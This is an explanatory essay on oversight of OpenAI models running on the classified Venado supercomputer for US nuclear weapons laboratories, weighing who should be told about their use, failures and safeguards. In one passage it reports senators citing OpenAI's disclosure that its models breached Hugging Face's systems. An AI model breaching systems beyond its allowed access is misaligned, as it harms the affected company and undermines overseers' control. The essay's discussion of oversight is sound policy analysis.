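# Public accountability for frontier AI use inside classified nuclear weapons programs

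## Commercial AI in nuclear weapons laboratories: who runs the work and who oversees it

Since at least August 2025, OpenAI's AI models have run on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, one of the places where the United States designs its nuclear weapons. The US government announced this. Venado serves researchers at all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The models were frontier models when they arrived, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose models then available.

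The laboratories have relied on computers for decades, and more heavily since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing after 1,054 tests (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2024). Testing was replaced by stockpile stewardship, which the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* describes as a program of computer modeling, non-nuclear experiments and diagnostic tools for predicting, among other things, how aging affects a weapon's parts. A general-purpose model that can analyze old test data fits easily into that work. It may also be used for more than maintenance. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, Vox, 2026) reported that a Los Alamos AI official hoped such tools could help find a less reactive high explosive and make weapon components cheaper and safer to manufacture.

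Much AI work at the same laboratories raises fewer difficulties. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* release describes the lab's own separate copy of ChatGPT, set up for questions that are sensitive but unclassified. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will also lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The Genesis Mission is a $5 billion DOE program, begun by executive order in November 2025, to speed up research with AI. Outsiders have the most difficulty when a commercial model sits on a classified machine and helps with weapons work.

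### Weapons research is a different thing from launch decisions

Public debate often confuses this work with AI in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications links through which a president would order the use of nuclear weapons. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar, told Scientific American in *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* that people who hear about AI and nuclear weapons jump to the idea of a machine deciding to launch. He said nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants that. He put it at the stupid end of what he calls the stupid-benign spectrum, with a grammar checker run over a policy memo at the benign end. Bob Webster, then Los Alamos's deputy director of weapons, had evidently met the same fear. He told Vox, "They think we're building Skynet," and denied that the lab was doing so.

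The Defense Department develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines and is responsible for command and control, while DOE and NNSA are responsible for the warheads. Specialists divide their work in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, has a program on AI in command, control and communications that is separate from its nuclear policy work, which includes Murphy's *Two Black Boxes*. An official promise that a human will always make the launch decision therefore does not address whether a model helped someone judge the condition of a warhead.

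The boundary is not clear everywhere. Scientific American counted seven challenges about nuclear weapons and national security among the 26 that DOE released for Genesis. One of the seven would combine sensor data, simulations and intelligence to detect and respond to a possible nuclear or radiological attack. Such software would not launch weapons, but officials might read its output in a crisis. Lin worries about such assessments because many people treat AI as an oracle.

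### Why the United States is the main case

The Atomic Weapons Establishment, a state-owned body under the Ministry of Defence, designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. It does not appear to have publicly confirmed running a commercial frontier model on classified weapons work. British officials would also be less free to speak than American ones, because the two governments have exchanged warhead information under a 1958 agreement and a British disclosure might also reveal American secrets.

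France, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea appear to have announced nothing as specific as NNSA did. This is only weak evidence that they don't use such models, because a government could run them for years without mentioning it. American law also makes it harder to learn about foreign programs from the US government. The secrecy category that protects US weapons designs can also cover information about other nations' atomic energy programs. Under the U.S. Code (2019), DOE (the statute still names its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission) and the Director of National Intelligence must jointly decide to remove such information from the category. If American intelligence learned of a deployment abroad, the finding might well fall into this category from the start.

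The American case is the one where outsiders have public information to examine. The government has named the supplier, the machine and the laboratories, and for years it has published budgets, committee reports and audits about the organizations involved.

### From Congress down to the supplier

**Congress** created NNSA in 2000 and funds it through two yearly laws. The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets policy and spending limits, and the Energy and Water Development appropriations act supplies the money. NNSA asked for $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.44 billion to develop, produce and maintain warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The Senate can also question the nominees for Secretary of Energy and NNSA Administrator before voting on whether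 to confirm them.

Duties to report begin at this link. Congress writes some of them into statute. Others come from the reports that committees attach to their bills, which lack the force of law, though agencies usually comply. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee used such a report to direct the NNSA Administrator to brief the "congressional defense committees" on the use of AI in weapons design and stockpile stewardship. The U.S. Code gives that phrase a fixed meaning for NNSA: the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, four committees in all. A senator who sits on neither committee has no place at the briefing by right, and a briefing need not leave behind a document that anyone else can read. (Readers who chase the statutes themselves will hit a small snag. Congress repealed and restated at least some of the nuclear security provisions in December 2025, moving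 them from Title 50 of the U.S. Code to Title 10, so older citations may lead nowhere.)

**The Department of Energy** has legal authority over nuclear weapons research and production under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as amended. It runs the classification system for weapons information and publishes an inventory of the ways it uses AI. Its inspector general audits the department and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. But when Congress set up the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a separately organized agency within the department, partly out of concern about security lapses in the weapons complex, it limited the authority of the Secretary and department staff over NNSA. An AI policy written at department headquarters may therefore reach the weapons laboratories only through NNSA, and perhaps in altered form.

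**NNSA** signs the laboratories' operating contracts. Its Administrator, Brandon Williams, is also DOE's Under Secretary for Nuclear Security (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The agency supervises each site from headquarters and through a field office of federal employees, most of whom work beside the facility they oversee. These employees are few compared with the contractor workforce. The agency's approvals, performance reviews and acceptances of risk are, at least in principle, federal records.

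The government owns the laboratories, but **managing contractors**, which are private or university-led organizations, run them under management and operating contracts. Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore. Triad National Security, formed by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, runs Los Alamos. Most of the scientists who use the model on Venado therefore work for a contractor, as does the laboratory's director. The contractor would be the first to create day-to-day records of who has an account, what they asked, which results they checked and what went wrong.

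NNSA and its contractors have argued for years about how closely the agency should supervise them, a dispute the Congressional Research Service traces through several official reviews. In 2014 a congressional advisory panel called the relationship "dysfunctional" and blamed, among other things, item-by-item federal checking that rewarded delay. The Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, an internal NNSA review in 2022, recommended moving approval authority to the lowest level possible, ideally the field office manager, and rewarding people for taking risks. There is a real case for this, since a laboratory that needs several signatures for a routine repair will not get much done. But in February 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that NNSA had set no goals and collected no data to show whether its reforms were working, or whether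 they raised the risk of fraud, waste and abuse. None of these reviews was about AI, but they are relevant because, under this approach, a decision to use a model for a new kind of weapons task could be made entirely at one site, and any records of it could stay there.

The supplier is OpenAI, working with Microsoft, but it is hard to tell who signed the deal with it. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it had entered a partnership with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported a deal with the government. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* described an "agreement" to put a model on Venado for the three laboratories to share. These may all describe a single arrangement, but who signed it affects where an outsider would look for the contract. If NNSA or DOE signed, a federal office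 holds it. If Triad signed as manager of the laboratory, the contract is initially in a company's files, and whether an outsider can get it depends partly on what the management contract says about who owns records.

OpenAI also sees less than usual of how its model is used and where it fails. With an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI runs the model on servers it controls and can watch for misuse or failure. Los Alamos runs Venado as part of a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, Vox reported, so the company cannot monitor the model remotely in the same way. If OpenAI or a Livermore physicist finds a systematic fault in a model, whether one must tell the other, and how fast, depends on the terms of the agreement and on who has the clearance to hear the details.

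The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 NDAA would let the NNSA Administrator use "other transaction authority", a power to sign agreements outside most ordinary federal procurement rules. The Senate committee's version had no such provision, and as of July 2026 Congress had enacted neither. Agencies like this authority because technology companies often refuse standard government terms. It would make it easier for NNSA to deal directly with an AI company, which would make clear who signed the agreement, but it would leave more of the reporting duties to negotiation.

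### Restricted Data

Most government secrets are national security information, which is classified under Executive Order 13526. An official with classification authority judges that releasing the information could damage national security, marks it, and sets a date or event for its declassification. A president can rewrite the order without Congress.

The Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear weapons information in a separate category called Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only if the government declassifies it or removes it under section 142 of the Act. DOE's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* explains that Congress made the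 definition broad because it thought nuclear weapons uniquely destructive and wanted firm government control over the technology. Because the definition begins with "all data", information that fits it is secret without anyone deciding to classify it, and is usually called "born classified". The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* notes that people have read the definition to cover information that no government agency had any part in creating.

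DOE's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations deals with the two systems separately, but Formerly Restricted Data falls awkwardly between them. Despite its name, it is still classified. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* entry defines it as information that DOE and the Defense Department have jointly judged to concern mainly the military use of atomic weapons, and that the government protects as national security information while keeping the stricter limits on sending it abroad.

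The definition of Restricted Data seems to apply fairly directly to AI, though this is an inference from its wording and rests on no published ruling about language models. If a model on Venado writes a paragraph about how a warhead component behaves, that paragraph is probably Restricted Data as soon as it is generated, even if no one reads it. The same is probably true of the prompt and of a physicist's note explaining why the answer was wrong. DOE wrote its booklet to help people recognize Restricted Data that carries no marking, so the problem predates AI, but a model that generates text all day for three laboratories creates much more unmarked material. A useful account of an AI failure may therefore be classified as soon as it is written, because describing the failure means describing the physics. A count of failures or users is much further from the statutory definition, though officials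 could still argue that such figures would reveal something when combined with others.

A security clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. An older text of the DOE rule in the Code of Federal Regulations defines an authorized holder as someone who has both the right clearance and a need to know, which in practice means that their official work requires the information. A Sandia engineer with a high clearance has no general right to read about a Livermore warhead. An auditor who wants to look at the model's logs must meet the same two conditions, so disputes over access can depend on what the auditor's job requires, even when nobody doubts the auditor's trustworthiness. DOE issues permits that give private parties access to some Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations excludes anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. An independent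 AI researcher therefore cannot apply for a permit to check how a model performs on weapons problems.

### Accountable to whom, and for what

Accountability here means that someone must explain a decision to a body that can check the explanation and act on it. This definition excludes some things that people often call accountability. NNSA explained a decision when it announced the Venado deployment, but readers of a press release cannot check the explanation. A laboratory's own safety review can be thorough and still not meet the definition if the reviewers report to the manager who wanted the model.

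Four audiences with different powers might receive the explanation. Congress has the most power because it can withhold money or change the law, but its members depend heavily on what NNSA chooses to bring to a briefing, and few have staff who could test a claim about a model's error rate. Auditors at GAO and the inspector general's office can demand documents and compare them with what officials have said, but they can only recommend changes. Independent researchers in universities, nonprofit groups and the press include many of the people best able to judge how language models fail. They have neither the clearance nor the need to know, so they work from published documents and Freedom of Information Act requests. The public has the least access and acts through elections and Congress, usually long after the decision.

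What these audiences might want to know falls under scope, incidents and safeguards.

Scope covers which models run on which classified systems, how many people use them, and what kinds of tasks they use them for. The phrase "national security research" can describe tidying computer code, summarizing old test reports or proposing changes to a component, and the differences between these tasks matter a good deal.

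An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, such as by leaking information or taking an unauthorized action. In a weapons laboratory, the most likely incident may be a wrong result that a scientist relies on for a while before someone catches it.

Safeguards are measures to prevent such events or catch them early. They include testing a model before use, limiting which files it can open, and having a person check its answers against an independent calculation. Safeguards are the easiest of these subjects for officials to discuss, because describing them in general terms carries little risk of revealing secrets, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to verify.

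How to interpret each answer also depends on the others. A report of no incidents is stronger evidence of safe use if thousands of people used the model for a year and were required to log every error than if twenty people tried it for a month.

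## Three views on who should be told what

People who agree that NNSA should explain its use of AI can disagree about who should hear the explanation. Some would rely on the cleared officials, committees and auditors who already oversee the weapons laboratories. Others want those committees and auditors to receive reports specifically about AI. A third group would also tell the public and independent researchers how widely the laboratories use AI models, what has gone wrong and what precautions they take.

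Hardly anyone seems to have publicly debated who should be told what about Venado specifically. NNSA's leaders have explained why they think AI in the laboratories is safe and useful, but they did so in press releases, speeches and an essay about a test vehicle, and nobody had asked them for more reporting. The main academic argument about overseeing secret AI covers national security as a whole. The closest anyone has come to directly demanding disclosure is a California watchdog group's request, which covers all of Livermore's AI work. Presenting the strongest version of each position therefore requires inferring part of it from its premises.

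### Leaving it to overseers who already have clearances

This case starts from the fact that the models do work the laboratories did, and had ways of checking, before they had language models. When NNSA announced the Venado deployment, its acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, said the agency was using AI to analyze diagnostic data, optimize experimental designs and improve facility operations. Alex Scheinker, a Los Alamos physicist who uses AI to run the lab's particle accelerator, told Vox, "It's just more math." If a model is a faster way to do one step in a program, the people who review the program already review the model.

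NNSA's Administrator, Williams (2026), made the fullest official statement in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. He distinguished designing and building warheads, where he thinks AI can do good, from deciding to use them. He wrote that people in the weapons complex have deeply absorbed the idea that AI may assist human decision-makers but can never replace their expertise or their accountability for the result. He added that only the government sees the model's outputs, because the laboratories run it on air-gapped (unconnected) computers.

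The vehicle in his title, Aires Tide, is probably the best evidence on this side. It carries instruments that measure the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The laboratories designed it with the help of a commercial frontier model, and NNSA made it partly by 3D printing. NNSA (2026) reports that scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah in May 2026, and calls both flights successful. A seriously flawed design would probably have failed in the air, whether a person or a model produced it. An overseer who trusts the flight test therefore has less need to know how the engineers used the model.

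Officials also worry about compilation risk, the danger that individually harmless facts reveal a secret when someone puts them together. Suppose NNSA published the number of people at each laboratory who used the model every quarter, along with the broad subjects they asked about. A foreign analyst who saw a sudden rise in questions about high explosives at one laboratory, a delayed shipment, and a line in the budget request might work out which warhead has a problem. If the model is commercial, a foreign intelligence service that knows which one the laboratories run can also buy access to a closely related model and study where it tends to go wrong. Officials can share all of this information with cleared committees and auditors without creating either danger.

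Publicity could also make the reporting worse. A scientist who expects a journalist to read about her mistake has a reason not to log it, and an overseer would rather have a candid log kept secret than a public one that leaves out mistakes. Reports also take up the time of people with both a clearance and some knowledge of AI, and there can't be many of them. Williams said at a June 2026 conference that federal purchasing cycles of five to seven years no longer fit the pace of AI (Jamison, 2026, *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission*). He might well see a new reporting duty as another source of delay, although he doesn't appear to have said so.

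Even if the models are just tools in programs someone already reviews, reviewers designed their questions for older tools. Laboratory leaders have sometimes presented AI as something new. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said in the NNSA announcement that OpenAI's reasoning models had never before served national security work on a government machine like Venado. Jason Pruet, then head of the lab's National Security AI Office, said that AI "has sparked a new era of scientific progress" when Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the partnership. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), which covers warheads, delivery systems and command and control in general, argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. A conventional physics code that gives a wrong answer will usually repeat it for the same input, and a programmer can look for the faulty line. A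 language model can give a fluent wrong answer that nobody can trace to a cause, and a different answer the next day.

Aires Tide is also a more favorable example than a warhead would be. Scientists no longer test-fire warheads. They rely instead on simulations and old test data, and they now ask the model to help with both. If a team uses the model both to propose a change to a component and to analyze the evidence that the change is safe, the check is weaker than it appears.

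Much therefore depends on how carefully people check the model's work. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". People tend to trust a machine's answer by default, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Dependence need not mean carelessness, though, since physicists depend on calculators too. NTI (2025), a report by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, warned that in launch decisions a "human in the loop" may be necessary but insufficient when AI can undermine the information that the human relies on. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026) is also mostly about command and control. In that conversation, Keating, the reporter who visited Los Alamos for Vox, asked what a human in the loop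 means if all the human's information comes from AI.

Keating also mentioned contrary evidence: researchers found that West Point cadets who had taken a course on AI were less prone to automation bias than the general public. Weapons physicists are trained skeptics and might do better still, but they might not if they're tired and the answer looks right. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often a scientist's check works at the laboratories.

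The reviews meant to cover all this may also be changing. *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'* (Salem, 2026) quotes the Administrator saying that his hardest decisions involved breaking with the agency's habits and that they "come with a lot of risk". He was talking about a plutonium production contract and a search for commercial lithium partners, and he may be right about both. But it is harder to rely on established oversight as an argument when the head of the agency is proud of departing from established practice.

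Another weakness is that cleared overseers can pass on only what reaches them, and some of that has to come from suppliers. In September 2026, James Wolff, NNSA's chief information officer, complained that vendors did not tell the agency about a problem or a breach "until it's in the news" (Wilkinson 2026, *Nuclear agency's top IT official*). He meant technology vendors in general and named no AI company. If NNSA first learns of a supplier's fault from the news, the committees that depend on NNSA don't find out any sooner.

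The weakest premise is that any detail may help an adversary, because officials don't act as if they believe it. NNSA published the type and number (2,560) of Venado's main chips, its location, and the laboratories that share it. In its version of the announcement, NNSA mentioned OpenAI's "o-series", while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named the exact model, o3. Although the premise would seem to forbid disclosing anything about safeguards, Williams later said that the licensed model came with guardrails (built-in limits on what a model will do) specially configured for national security work.

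A better argument for secrecy is that some details would help an adversary and only cleared officials can tell which ones. This is quite plausible, but it shifts the dispute to who should choose what to release, and those officials have reasons to prefer good news. NNSA announced that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than traditional methods would have allowed. In the same announcement, it did not name the AI model, explain how engineers checked its output or say how many of its suggestions they rejected. Besides ordinary pride, officials have a strategic motive to publicize success. Williams argues that the ability to field tailored weapons quickly discourages rivals from seeking an advantage of their own, and it can only discourage rivals who know about it. Publicizing success therefore helps deterrence, while publicizing failure could hurt it. This doesn't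 show that anyone has hidden a failure, but it does make official announcements a poor guide to how often the models fail.

### Telling Congress and the auditors about the AI itself

Suppose a budget team checks whether Venado is the machine NNSA paid for, a security team checks whether classified data could leak out of it, and a program team checks whether a warhead project that uses it is on schedule. Venado could pass all three reviews even if the model running on it gave wrong answers about how plutonium ages, which is one of the subjects NNSA listed for the model. Supporters of AI-specific reports want someone to also ask which models the laboratories use, which tasks they use them for, and how they check the results.

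The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has given this position its best theoretical support, though she writes about national security AI in general and not about the weapons laboratories. She calls the problem the "double black box" because secrecy hides a government program from the public, and the AI inside the program is hard for anyone to understand, including the officials who use it. The public normally relies on stand-ins who are allowed to see secret programs, and in an article for Just Security, Deeks names Congress, the courts, executive branch lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. They ask officials to justify what they did, which breaks down if the officials can't fully explain it themselves. Deeks still thinks the country must rely heavily on the stand-ins, along with some alternatives, and she promises no "silver bullet".

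Her argument applies fairly well to the laboratories. Suppose a committee staff member asks why Los Alamos believes that a certain part will last another 20 years. If the estimate came from a conventional code, the laboratory can show the equations and the inputs. If a language model chose some of the inputs, or summarized the old test reports behind the estimate, the laboratory also has to show which parts the model worked on and who redid them by hand, which it can do only if somebody recorded this at the time. This is perhaps the strongest argument for a reporting duty. A laboratory that must report each year how it checked the model's work has to keep records of the checking, so the duty would do much of its good before anyone in Washington read the report.

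The duty also looks easy to meet, at least for now, because new models don't arrive on a closed machine unannounced. Vox reported that OpenAI staff came to Los Alamos under armed guard in May 2025 with locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. NNSA should have no trouble listing deliveries like that. The list may grow, however. According to Jamison, the agency has launched a cloud service for secret and Restricted Data and is working with commercial providers such as Amazon Web Services to replace isolated development systems with ones that keep up with industry. If new models reach classified work through a shared cloud, overseers will find it harder to reconstruct who used what.

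Some members of Congress have acted as if they hold this view, as when the Senate Armed Services Committee asked NNSA for a briefing on AI in weapons work. Other members have addressed frontier models generally. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* describes an August 2026 letter in which senators cited OpenAI's disclosure that its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a technology startup, as evidence that capable AI needs more federal oversight. OpenAI also supplies Venado, but the breach did not happen in a weapons laboratory and is no evidence that anything similar has happened in one.

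In February 2025, Senator Edward J. Markey and Representative Don Beyer, members of a congressional working group on nuclear weapons, wrote to the Secretary of Energy about reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, had gained access to the Department of Energy (Senator Edward J. Markey's office, 2025). Their letter, which was not about AI, cited media accounts that one person without the proper clearance had received access to the department's IT system over the objections of department officials. Whether or not those accounts were true, two legislators with a declared interest in nuclear weapons were relying on the press to learn what was going on in the department that keeps the weapons secrets. A standing duty to report would make legislators less dependent on journalists happening to find out.

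Those who think existing oversight is enough can answer that Congress knew about OpenAI's partnership with the laboratories. Axios reported that members and their staff attended the January 2025 meeting in Washington where the company announced it. Their attendance supports this view only a little, because a company chooses what to show in a product demonstration, and OpenAI's product chief planned to use the meeting for an off-the-record demonstration of unreleased features.

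The weakest part of this position is its assumption that committees and auditors could use the reports they received. Deeks's own work gives reasons to doubt this. In a lecture described by Carnegie Mellon University, she called oversight by Congress and the courts imperfect and reactive, meaning that it usually starts after something has gone wrong. A reviewer in Lawfare wrote that she predicts the traditional overseers will find it increasingly hard to check secret uses of AI. If so, another classified report may not help them much, because they would read that "a qualified scientist verified the outputs" and might not know what to ask next. The laboratory would also write the report from its own records, so an error that nobody noticed would not appear in it.

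This objection is serious, but it probably doesn't defeat the proposal. Congress and GAO can hire people who understand language models, and if a report covered the same questions every year, even a non-specialist could notice if the number of tasks tripled while the number of checks did not. A simpler objection is that the proposal may be redundant, because auditors with clearances might already have the power to ask about AI during an ordinary audit. Whether a special duty would add anything depends largely on whether they already ask.

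### Telling the public and independent researchers

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, has published the most specific set of demands. It notes that about 89% of the laboratory's requested budget for fiscal year 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. In July 2026 Livermore said it would lead 10 projects under the Genesis Mission and take part in 19 more. Many of these appear to be basic science or energy research, but the group argues that they may strengthen the same staff, machines and models that the weapons programs use. It wants DOE and the laboratory to disclose, before the projects go ahead, their scope, funding, locations, contractors and companies, infrastructure needs and connections to classified or weapons programs.

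The group also wants officials to be more exact when they promise human oversight. It doesn't consider it enough for a scientist or manager to look over a model's output. It asks for clear standards on when staff may and may not use AI, independent verification, a record of uncertainty, and accountability when an AI-assisted recommendation turns out to be wrong. These requests cover scope and safeguards. The group does not explicitly ask for a published count of AI incidents, which would go further.

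The group's most persuasive argument is about safety at the site. DOE has described AI tools that would help with safety paperwork and planning experiments. "In ordinary office work, a bad AI summary may be annoying," the group writes. In a building with high explosives or radioactive material, a summary that omits a hazard could affect what protective equipment people wear or whether a job goes ahead. The people at risk are workers and neighbors, most of whom will never attend a classified briefing, and a defense committee in Washington is unlikely to ask about the ventilation in one building. Residents have traditionally followed site safety through environmental documents, safety analyses, cleanup reports and meeting minutes. The group fears that more of the reasoning behind those documents will move into classified data, proprietary software and internal model outputs. Residents might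 still receive the same documents but understand less about how anyone reached the conclusions in them.

A broader argument is that closed oversight can fail without anyone outside noticing, because outsiders can't distinguish a committee that asks hard questions and gets good answers in secret from one that never asks. The Wilkinson article contains an inexact example. Wolff said NNSA's other checks had missed an "incredible risk" in one of its system providers, which a small firm then helped the agency find. NNSA was dropping the provider, he said, but much of the rest of the government and the economy was still exposed to the same risk. Because the firm was working with NNSA, the example supports adding independent reviewers more clearly than it supports publication. It still gives publication some support, since the article doesn't name the provider and a hospital or bank that reads it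 can't tell whether it is a customer.

The argument about the supplier has no close parallel in older disputes about nuclear secrecy. Companies that build warhead parts do not usually sell something similar to the public, but OpenAI in effect does. OpenAI wrote in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that it works alongside scientists to learn where AI helps and where it falls short. At one event across nine national laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists tried its models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback for future development. Lessons from that event could improve the products it sells to the public. But if a physicist on Venado finds that the model invents a material's properties under certain conditions, that finding may stay inside the laboratory, and an engineer elsewhere may be misled by the same fault in a related model.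 Researchers who study the public models might also find a fault that matters to the laboratories, but to warn them, they would need to know which model the laboratories run.

This assumes that the classified and public versions behave alike, but Williams said the laboratories' model had specially configured guardrails, so a finding about what one version refuses to do may not apply to the other. Mistakes about physics probably do carry over, because guardrails mainly affect what a model will discuss rather than its underlying knowledge, though this is a guess, since no outsider can examine the classified system. The versions will also become less alike over time if the laboratories update theirs less often than OpenAI updates its public products.

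It is also doubtful that people without clearances could do much with what they were told. Suppose NNSA announced that it had recorded 12 AI incidents in a year. Readers could not tell whether these were formatting mistakes or near misses, and no outsider could check the number. A low figure might reassure people who ought to be worried, and the laboratory that logged incidents most honestly might be penalized for its high count.

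Some of what supporters of public disclosure ask for is ordinary information about public works: electricity and water use, construction plans, funding and company names. Most of it seems unlikely to help someone understand a warhead. A list showing which AI projects serve which weapons programs, however, is close to the kind of compilation that worries officials. Tri-Valley CAREs asks for all of this in one sentence, but a government could sensibly agree to some requests and refuse others.

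People who favor disclosure can also point to secrecy that has no particular connection to the weapons laboratories. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier AI models in August 2026 and had not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This suggests that an administration may keep its AI procedures secret even where the Atomic Energy Act isn't the obvious reason.

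No amount of evidence about error rates would settle the whole disagreement. Williams wrote that he and other NNSA leaders want to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those in the current program, and that AI is the main technology that would let them move faster. Someone could accept that every calculation was correct and every auditor diligent, and still think citizens should know how AI is changing the pace of weapons work, because the weapons are built in their name. Someone else could think voters settle this when they elect a Congress and a president.

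### The factual questions on which the views part

Most of the other disagreements depend on facts, and a reader who knew the answers to six questions could reject much of each side's argument.

- How much is already public? If officials have released the names of models, the kinds of tasks and the general safeguards without any sign of harm, it becomes hard to maintain that any detail is dangerous. If they have mostly released launch announcements and success stories, outsiders know less than the volume of publicity suggests.
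- Is Congress told? The existence of a briefing settles little. It matters whether NNSA tells the committees which tasks the models perform and how scientists check the answers.
- Do auditors look? An inspector general or a GAO team that already examines AI in classified weapons work would weaken the case for a special reporting duty. One that examines budgets, schedules and network security, and stops there, would leave open the gap that supporters of such a duty describe.
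- What can outsiders obtain? A journalist or researcher can ask for contracts, approvals and policies under the Freedom of Information Act. If useful records come back with the sensitive parts blacked out, the public may need persistence more than it needs a new law.
- Would a failure surface? Everyone's argument leans on this one. Existing oversight is adequate only if errors reach the overseers, and new reports to Congress or the public can contain only the errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. A wrong answer that a physicist catches and quietly corrects may leave no trace, and one that nobody catches certainly won't.
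- Is safe disclosure possible? A yearly total for all three laboratories reveals much less than a monthly figure for one warhead program, but it also tells the reader less. The demand for public reporting depends on finding figures that are coarse enough to protect weapons information and still detailed enough for an outsider to notice when something has gone wrong.

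## What official announcements, inventories and press visits reveal

Almost everything the public knows about the model on Venado comes from a few documents that appeared over 18 months. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on the machine and then move it to a classified network. The o-series was a line of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI published its own statement the same day. On August 28, the laboratory and NNSA each posted a version of a notice that the model was running. OpenAI mentioned the deployment again in a December 2025 statement and in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July. The only detailed account by an outsider is Keating's article, which Vox published on April 2, 2026, about three months after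 he visited the laboratory.

An overseer would want to ask the same eight questions about any system like this one. The table shows how fully each source answers them.

| Question | Los Alamos National Laboratory, January 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory and NNSA, August 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Vox, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Partly: latest o-series | Answered by the laboratory (o3), partly by NNSA (o-series) | Partly: o1 or another o-series model; later, "advanced reasoning models" | Answered: o3 |
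| Network | Partly: classified, at some later date | Answered: classified since "earlier this year" | Unanswered | Answered: classified since August 2025, no internet connection |
| Number of users | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered: heavy demand, no figure |
| Tasks | Partly: broad fields of research | Partly: plutonium aging, biological threats | Partly: nuclear security in general | Partly: weapons research, with a few hoped-for examples |
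| Tests before use | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| Limits on use | Unanswered | Unanswered | Partly: a review of use cases | Unanswered |
| Contract terms and cost | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| Incidents | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |

### Which model, and since when

The two August notices match almost word for word, except that Los Alamos named the model as o3 while NNSA wrote "o-series", a label that covered several models of differing ability. Officials can't have been very worried about disclosing the name, because Los Alamos belongs to NNSA's own complex and its notice was still online in 2026. A press officer may have thought that "o3" would mean nothing to most readers.

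The product name also only roughly identifies the laboratories' copy. Williams has said that the copy's guardrails were specially configured. Keating wrote in Vox that information from more than 1,000 old nuclear tests "is now training data for artificial intelligence", which raises the possibility of a bigger difference. If the laboratories trained o3 further on that information, the altered weights might be Restricted Data, and researchers who test the public o3 would learn less about the one on Venado. Keating may instead have meant that scientists give the model old test records when they ask it a question, which doesn't change the weights, or that the laboratories train separate models of their own. NNSA could state which is true in one sentence, and the answer seems unlikely to help a foreign government.

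It is also unclear when classified work could begin. The laboratory wrote in January 2025 that the machine would move to a classified network, and on August 28 that it had moved "earlier this year". Vox dated the move to August. That fits the laboratory's statements, but "earlier this year" is an odd way to describe something from the same month, and Vox may have taken its date from the August 28 notice.

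The date of Venado's move matters because OpenAI's staff delivered the weights in May. If Venado moved in August, scientists may have had up to three months to try o3 on ordinary research before anyone could use it with weapons data. If Venado moved before May, there was no such trial period on that machine. The armed guards who accompanied the weights don't indicate when Venado moved, since the weights would have been worth stealing whichever network they were going to.

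Vox's count of 3,480 Nvidia chips in Venado matches the August notices, which list 2,560 main chips and 920 chips of a second type. The figures appear to conflict only if the second type is left out.

Nobody appears to have announced a later model for classified weapons work than the one that reached the laboratories in May 2025. In December 2025 and again in July 2026, OpenAI wrote only that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. Either the laboratories still use the May 2025 model, or somebody has replaced it without telling the public. An old model makes mistakes that newer ones avoid, but its users have had time to learn its faults and would have to learn those of a replacement.

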